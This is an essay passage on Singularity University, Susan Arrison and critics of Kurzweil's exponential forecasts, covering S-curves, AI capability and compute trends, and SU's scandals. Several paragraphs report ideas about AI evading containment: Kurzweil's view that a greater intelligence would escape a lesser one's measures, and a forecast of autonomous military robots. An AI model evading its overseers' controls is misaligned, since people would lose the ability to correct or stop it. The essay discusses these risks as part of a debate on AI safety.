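The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses American medicines, normally approves a drug for a particular disease and doesn't count ageing as one. A company with a drug that slows ageing must therefore test it against a recognised disease first. The agency has begun to discuss this, and in May 2026 a foundation that supports it held a public meeting on longevity that Longevity.Technology's *FDA, ARPA-H and XPRIZE map out the longevity regulatory frontier* called a landmark. According to Roffer's (2026) summary of the same report,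 developers are for now relying on measures of how well the body functions and on "stepping stone" approvals for narrower conditions. The meeting suggests that officials now know about the problem, though it didn't change the rules.

### What she has said about AI

Arrison made her fullest remarks on AI in the days after the Singularity Summit of October 2008, between the meeting at Ames and the launch of SU. In her column, TechNewsWorld's *Technological Singularity*, she wrote that people might one day build a machine able to make itself smarter. She thought a computer that could "either save or threaten humanity" was still a long way off, but because technology was accelerating, "it doesn't hurt to start pondering that possible future now". She later made the same argument for SU, using the liver as her example instead of AI. She didn't say which outcome she thought more likely, or what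 anyone should do about the threat.

Most of the column is about other people's talks. Arrison reported Dharmendra Modha's estimate that a supercomputer might simulate a human brain by 2018. Melanie Swan gave SU's students the same date the following summer. Arrison's warmest praise went to Justin Rattner of Intel, who distanced himself from the utopians. She singled out his work on transistors that might let doctors sequence genes in their own offices, a medical use that drew her interest even at a conference on AI.

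She didn't discuss AI in her own talk at the Summit three years later. Danaylov interviewed her that week, and the topics he listed include her view of the singularity and "our chances of surviving it". He published the interview as a recording without summarizing her answer, and no transcript is known. The phrase is Danaylov's, so it doesn't show that she was worried.

In the Lifespan.io interview, Arrison called AI probably technology's most important contribution to ageing research and said almost every biotechnology company now used it. The interviewer objected that AI can give researchers correct results without showing how it reached them. Arrison agreed that it was "kind of nebulous", but thought people had a little more control over AI than over biology because "at least you code the thing that's going in". This is only partly true. Engineers write the program that trains a modern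 AI system, but the system learns most of its behaviour from data, and they often can't explain the result. Still, she was talking about laboratory tools, and it would be unfair to treat a passing remark as her theory of AI safety.

Her known appearances since then have been about longevity. In January 2023 she was a guest on *H-SPAN Podcast EP 4* (2023), produced by her own organisation, A4LI. In 2025 she spoke about investment at a workshop on AI and biology, in a session recorded as the Foresight Institute's *Investing in Longevity Bio @ AI X Bio Workshop '25*. She has no known public position on AI alignment.

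## What critics said about the institution's optimism, and the replies

Arrison's case for SU assumed that large technological changes were coming quickly. Kurzweil had argued for this in far more detail, so the most serious critics wrote about his forecasts and mentioned SU, if at all, as a place that taught those forecasts. Journalists also criticised SU itself, first for its guest list and later for its conduct. None of the allegations described here concerns Arrison.

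### Whether the trends last

The science writer Adam Becker argued in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that every exponential trend ends sooner or later. In "Machines of Loving Grace", his chapter on Kurzweil, he used one of Kurzweil's own illustrations to argue against him. Lily pads that double their coverage every few days will spread from 1% of a pond to all of it within a few weeks, then stop because the pond is full. Growth that slows as it nears a limit follows an S-curve.

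A forecaster can't see the limit in the early data. Suppose a technology starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and has a ceiling of K. A standard S-curve gives its performance after t years as

P(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t))

While P is small compared with K, this is almost exactly 2^t, or plain doubling.

| Years from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
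| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five years, even the technology with the low ceiling is only 3% behind the one with no ceiling, and few measurements of progress are accurate enough to detect that gap. A technology that has reached 1% of its ceiling is about 1% behind, although it has fewer than seven doublings left. A forecaster can't find the ceiling in time from the curve alone and needs to know something about the physics or the economics.

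Kurzweil accepted that each method of computing follows an S-curve, but replied that a new method takes over when the old one reaches its limits. Becker's best counterexample to this is human speed. For thousands of years nobody could reliably travel faster than a horse, about 35 mph. Then trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets each took over from the last, as Kurzweil's argument requires, until three Apollo 10 astronauts reached 24,816 mph in May 1969. Becker wrote in 2025 that nobody had gone faster since. If speed had kept growing at its average rate since 1830, astronauts would have been travelling at about 350,000 mph by 2025.

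Kurzweil could answer that his law is about information technologies, and a rocket isn't one. But he didn't always keep to that limit. Carole Cadwalladr of the Observer attended an SU course in Los Angeles in 2012, and her report also appeared as the Mail & Guardian's *Meet the people who are building our future* (2012). She heard Kurzweil, speaking as a hologram from Boston, tell the class that health had become "an exponential technology" and that 3D printing would do the same for "the world of physical things". Becker's example counts against the broader version of the law that SU's customers heard that day, but not against the narrower one.

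Becker also pointed to the growing research effort needed to keep a trend going. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-millionfold, but economists at Stanford and MIT found that the research effort behind each doubling had risen 18-fold. Becker called this diminishing returns, and in terms of discoveries per researcher he was right. But research effort doubled only about every ten years, while transistor counts doubled every two. The results were still well worth the effort, though the trend can last only as long as somebody can keep increasing that effort.

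Becker was more persuasive about history as a whole. Kurzweil had plotted milestones from the first cells to the internet and found that they came faster and faster. Becker thought this was mostly an effect of memory, since people recall recent events in detail but only a few distant ones. Kurzweil's list left out gunpowder, the germ theory of disease and the periodic table, none of which fits the pattern. Kurzweil had found the same trend in lists from fifteen different sources, but those lists could share the same bias because they were also drawn up by people looking back from the present.

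Becker's doubts about AI have held up less well. He suspected that modern computers might be too weak or too unlike brains to run a human-level AI, and thought that if such an AI needed something like a brain and a body, it was a very long way off. Current AI systems may work nothing like a brain, but this hasn't limited them much. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on an index of AI capabilities kept by the research group Epoch AI. Its score was higher than an earlier trend for such models would have predicted. A technology close to its limit should instead fall below its old trend. They also reported that a freely downloadable model had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

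The supply of computing power is also still growing exponentially. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Josh You estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This supports Kurzweil less than it appears to, because he plotted how much computing a dollar buys, while Epoch's total also rises when companies spend more. Ten years at this rate would multiply quarterly sales by about 9,500, and growth has already slowed since a surge in 2023. The figures so far would also fit the early part of an S-curve, in which growth later levels off.

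Prices are closer to what Kurzweil had in mind. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Companies are also getting more out of their chips. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster than raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6×.

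Whether all this continues may depend on whether AI can supply the extra research effort that Becker thought would run out. There is some evidence that it has started to. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though its range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which is the feedback loop that Kurzweil's law describes. But *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that when researchers asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. AI seems to be making human researchers much faster without yet being able to replace them.

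### Who chooses the problems, and who benefits

Nicholas Carr found the founding meeting of September 2008 funny and slightly sinister. He wrote on his blog, Rough Type, that a group photograph looked like "the New Age wing of the military-industrial complex". He said of the organisers' request for secrecy, "The last thing you want to do is frighten the humans." Dharmendra Modha of IBM had posted a short, admiring account of the day on his own website, but it soon disappeared.

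This is more mockery than argument, and the secrecy lasted less than five months, which is ordinary for an organisation preparing to launch. But Carr had noticed that although Diamandis told the meeting SU would train leaders to guide new technologies for the benefit of humanity, the people in the room were mainly technologists, executives and investors. One of Carr's readers pointed out that Bill Joy, who wanted to halt some of this research, wasn't among them. The reporter from Popular Science thought SU sounded "a little cultish" before he visited, but he found the first students "stunningly sane".

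Cadwalladr's account is the most useful because she took part. Diamandis told about 50 people to pick one of humanity's grand challenges and find an idea that could help a billion people. Each table had a subject, such as education, poverty or water. She sat at the food table with the second-richest man in Mexico, the chief operating officer of Forbes and the founder of a biotechnology company. They began suggesting ideas at once, including artificial meat. Their energy impressed her, and she ended up believing there were "reasons to be cheerful".

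The sharpest criticism in Cadwalladr's report came from Simon Levene, a venture capitalist who had paid $5,000 for three days and thought he had probably learned more than on his Harvard MBA. But he worried that the course skipped over "very real ethical and regulatory issues". He trusted neither the market nor governments to deal with them and wanted international oversight. Diamandis told Cadwalladr he had seen people do extraordinary things, and asked whether she had too. She had, but that doesn't answer Levene's worry, because people can also do extraordinary harm, for instance with a virus.

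A Marxist essay in the journal Insurgent Notes took the objection much further. It accused Kurzweil's followers, whom SU was training, of offering "a panacea of technological fixes as opposed to social change". The essay argued that capitalism causes the environmental crisis, so better machines can't end it, and that the rich will enjoy longer lives and enhanced brains while other people struggle to live at all. It also made the clever point that Kurzweil and his allies had petitioned the United Nations to adopt their solutions, which they would hardly need to do if the future were already settled.

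The optimists usually reply that technology gets cheaper. Diamandis liked to say that a Masai warrior with a mobile phone had better communications than the American president had 25 years earlier. Phones did reach poor people, and faster than most governments could have run telephone lines to them. But phones are an unusually easy case, because a person can buy and use one without a hospital, a court or a road. The start-up Matternet, which Wikipedia's *Singularity Group* traces to an SU group in 2011, tried to get round missing roads by delivering goods with drones. The idea is sensible, but a drone can't carry most of what a lorry can, and neither Matternet nor Getaround has reached anything like a billion people.

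Kapoor and his co-authors offer a better way to think about the disagreement, though they don't discuss SU. They accept that AI will transform society, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace. In medicine, their example, many optimists expect very capable AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while sceptics reply that clinical trials take years however fast a company finds the drug. Kapoor and his colleagues agree with the sceptics about the delay, but think they should also ask which trials could be faster and what regulators would have to change.

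This is a fair criticism of much of SU's early teaching, which spent weeks on what technology could do and much less time on the organisations that would have to use it. It also applies to critics who treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. SU has since moved some way towards their position, because its executives now spend part of the week on redesigning jobs around AI. However, redesigning jobs within a company does not reform outside institutions such as drug regulators.

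### Kurzweil's answer to the danger of AI

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described dangerous scenarios for genetic engineering and nanotechnology but left AI out of that section. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who otherwise liked the book, called this "puzzling" in his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005). Kurzweil addressed AI briefly later. He expected it to be embedded in people's bodies and brains, and concluded that "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

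Hibbard asked, "But which of us?" He thought the rich and powerful would have the technology first, and everyone else would get it later only if they allowed it. He pointed out that people also build and control nuclear weapons, and nobody concludes that the weapons need no regulation. Kurzweil recommended an open free market as the best way to give AI human values. Yet in October 2005 he and Bill Joy argued in the New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard wanted to know why AI, which he considered more dangerous than a virus, should have fewer safeguards.

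Another difficulty is that Kurzweil puts human-level AI in 2029 and the full merger in 2045, so very capable AI could exist for up to 16 years without being "us" in any strong sense. He would probably reply that the merger is gradual and that people already depend on their phones. But depending on a phone doesn't give people control over what its maker does next.

Kurzweil also conceded that no purely technical strategy could contain a hostile AI, because a greater intelligence would always evade the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard replied that engineers should design AI that doesn't aim to evade them. Alignment researchers now pursue much the same goal. In a later essay, *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) allowed that humans might never lose control of their machines and worried more about which humans would control them. He argued that if people could buy larger artificial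 brains, and larger brains made them richer, nobody born poor could ever catch up.

SU's own teachers were often less calm than Kurzweil. At the course Cadwalladr attended, the former astronaut Dan Barry, who taught robotics, showed videos of military robots and said he could see no end to their development. He said humans would eventually be too slow to operate them, so their makers would let them act on their own, and that this would end in "Terminator." Students therefore heard about the danger, but Barry had no plan for dealing with it.

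Becker thought such fears rested on confusion. He argued that psychologists can't agree on whether general intelligence exists, so it isn't clear what an explosion of it would be. The futurist David Wood mocked this argument on his website, dw2blog, by imagining prehistoric chimpanzees reassuring one another that they would stay in charge because humans had no single quality that made them superior. Wood also denied that worry about AI depends on smooth exponential progress. He was right about that, because an AI system that can already do serious damage remains dangerous even if progress stops the following year.

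In a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, every author thought that AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Arrival in 2027 would be two years before Kurzweil's date for human-level AI and 18 years before the merger that was supposed to make it safe.

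The forecast could easily be wrong. Lifland and colleagues published it in a hurry, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and relied heavily on METR's estimate for a single company. Their earlier scenario was too fast. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in that scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Even if the new forecast is off by several years, Hibbard's question would still be urgent, and Kurzweil's answer to it would be no more useful.

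### The institution's own conduct

When SU became a company in 2013, it took the name Singularity Education Group and kept "Singularity University" as a brand, according to Orlotti (2018). The new company was a California benefit corporation, which meant its directors had to consider a public benefit as well as profit. The change let SU do both commercial and charitable work. By 2018 it was charging $14,500 for a week of executive training.

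That February, Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation headlined "Silicon Valley's Singularity University Has Some Serious Reality Problems". According to Wikipedia's summary, Bloomberg's reporters described allegations that a teacher had sexually harassed a student and that an executive had aided theft, as well as allegations of discrimination. Bloomberg also reported that SU had lost funding from Google and laid off 14 people.

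SU's chief executive replied two days later in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He wrote that many of the accusations concerned "a predecessor organization" and people who had since left. He also said that SU didn't tolerate discrimination or impropriety, and that outside audits had repeatedly found that its employment practices complied with the rules. According to Nail, Google had only reduced its support for the summer course, and had done so because SU had already decided to postpone and redesign it. He said the 14 employees had lost their jobs because of the postponement.

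His account of the sequence is plausible. He also corrected the impression that Google had abandoned SU by reporting that it was still backing another of SU's start-up programmes. But he confirmed that Google had cut its support, that 14 people had gone and that SU had suspended its best-known course. The argument about a predecessor is weaker, because Nail had run SU since 2011, two years before it became a company, and stayed on as chief executive after the change. He also didn't name the auditors.

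In November 2019, Bloomberg reported that Nail was leaving and that SU would cut more staff. Slashdot excerpted the story as *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. Bloomberg called this part of "an extended decline". Erik Anderson, SU's executive chairman, gave a milder explanation, emailing the faculty that Nail was leaving to pursue new career opportunities.

Even if all true, these allegations would not change the fact that computing has become exponentially cheaper, but they matter for the claim that SU knew how to prepare leaders to solve the world's problems. An organisation can teach that subject well and still treat its own staff badly, but customers who were paying for SU's judgement had reason to care.

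The Abundance 360 Summit of January 2021 is harder to separate from SU's ideas. Diamandis created the conference, and SU was its parent company. Eileen Guo investigated it for MIT Technology Review, in an article reprinted in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2021). About 30 patrons, most of whom had paid around $30,000 for a year's membership, met indoors near Los Angeles while California banned all gatherings. Including staff and speakers, at least 84 people were there, mostly without masks. At least 32 attendees later tested positive for COVID-19, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Attendees of COVID-19 superspreader conference in California offered fake infection treatments afterward*.

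SU had postponed its November executive programme. On 30 November its head of content, James Del, emailed Diamandis and copied in SU's chief executive. He warned that the summit looked like "a PR crisis waiting to happen" and urged them to promote only the online version. Diamandis went ahead. In a blog post afterwards he wrote that he was "humbled and pained", and argued that the event had been a studio broadcast with a small live audience, not a conference. Guo found that the organisers hadn't applied for a film permit. Diamandis suggested they hadn't needed a separate one, because the office often hosted broadcasts. He admitted that nobody had reported the cases to the health department, and said that he and half his staff had been ill.

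Wikipedia unfairly files this episode under "COVID denialism". Diamandis had co-founded a company to develop a COVID-19 vaccine, and he had everyone at the summit tested daily. His mistake was to think that testing made masks and quarantine unnecessary, and he wrote that he was "flabbergasted" to discover how unreliable some of the tests were. Critics had long accused SU of relying on technology when people needed to change their behaviour, and its co-founder did so at the summit.

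Diamandis had also missed the lesson SU taught most often, which was about exponential growth. In mid-March 2020, with American infections doubling every few days, he tweeted that "the level of panic is doing as much damage". Becker did little better. He recalled that early that year he saw a forecast that cases would reach the hundreds of thousands by the end of March, looked for a mistake in it, found none, and still didn't quite believe it.
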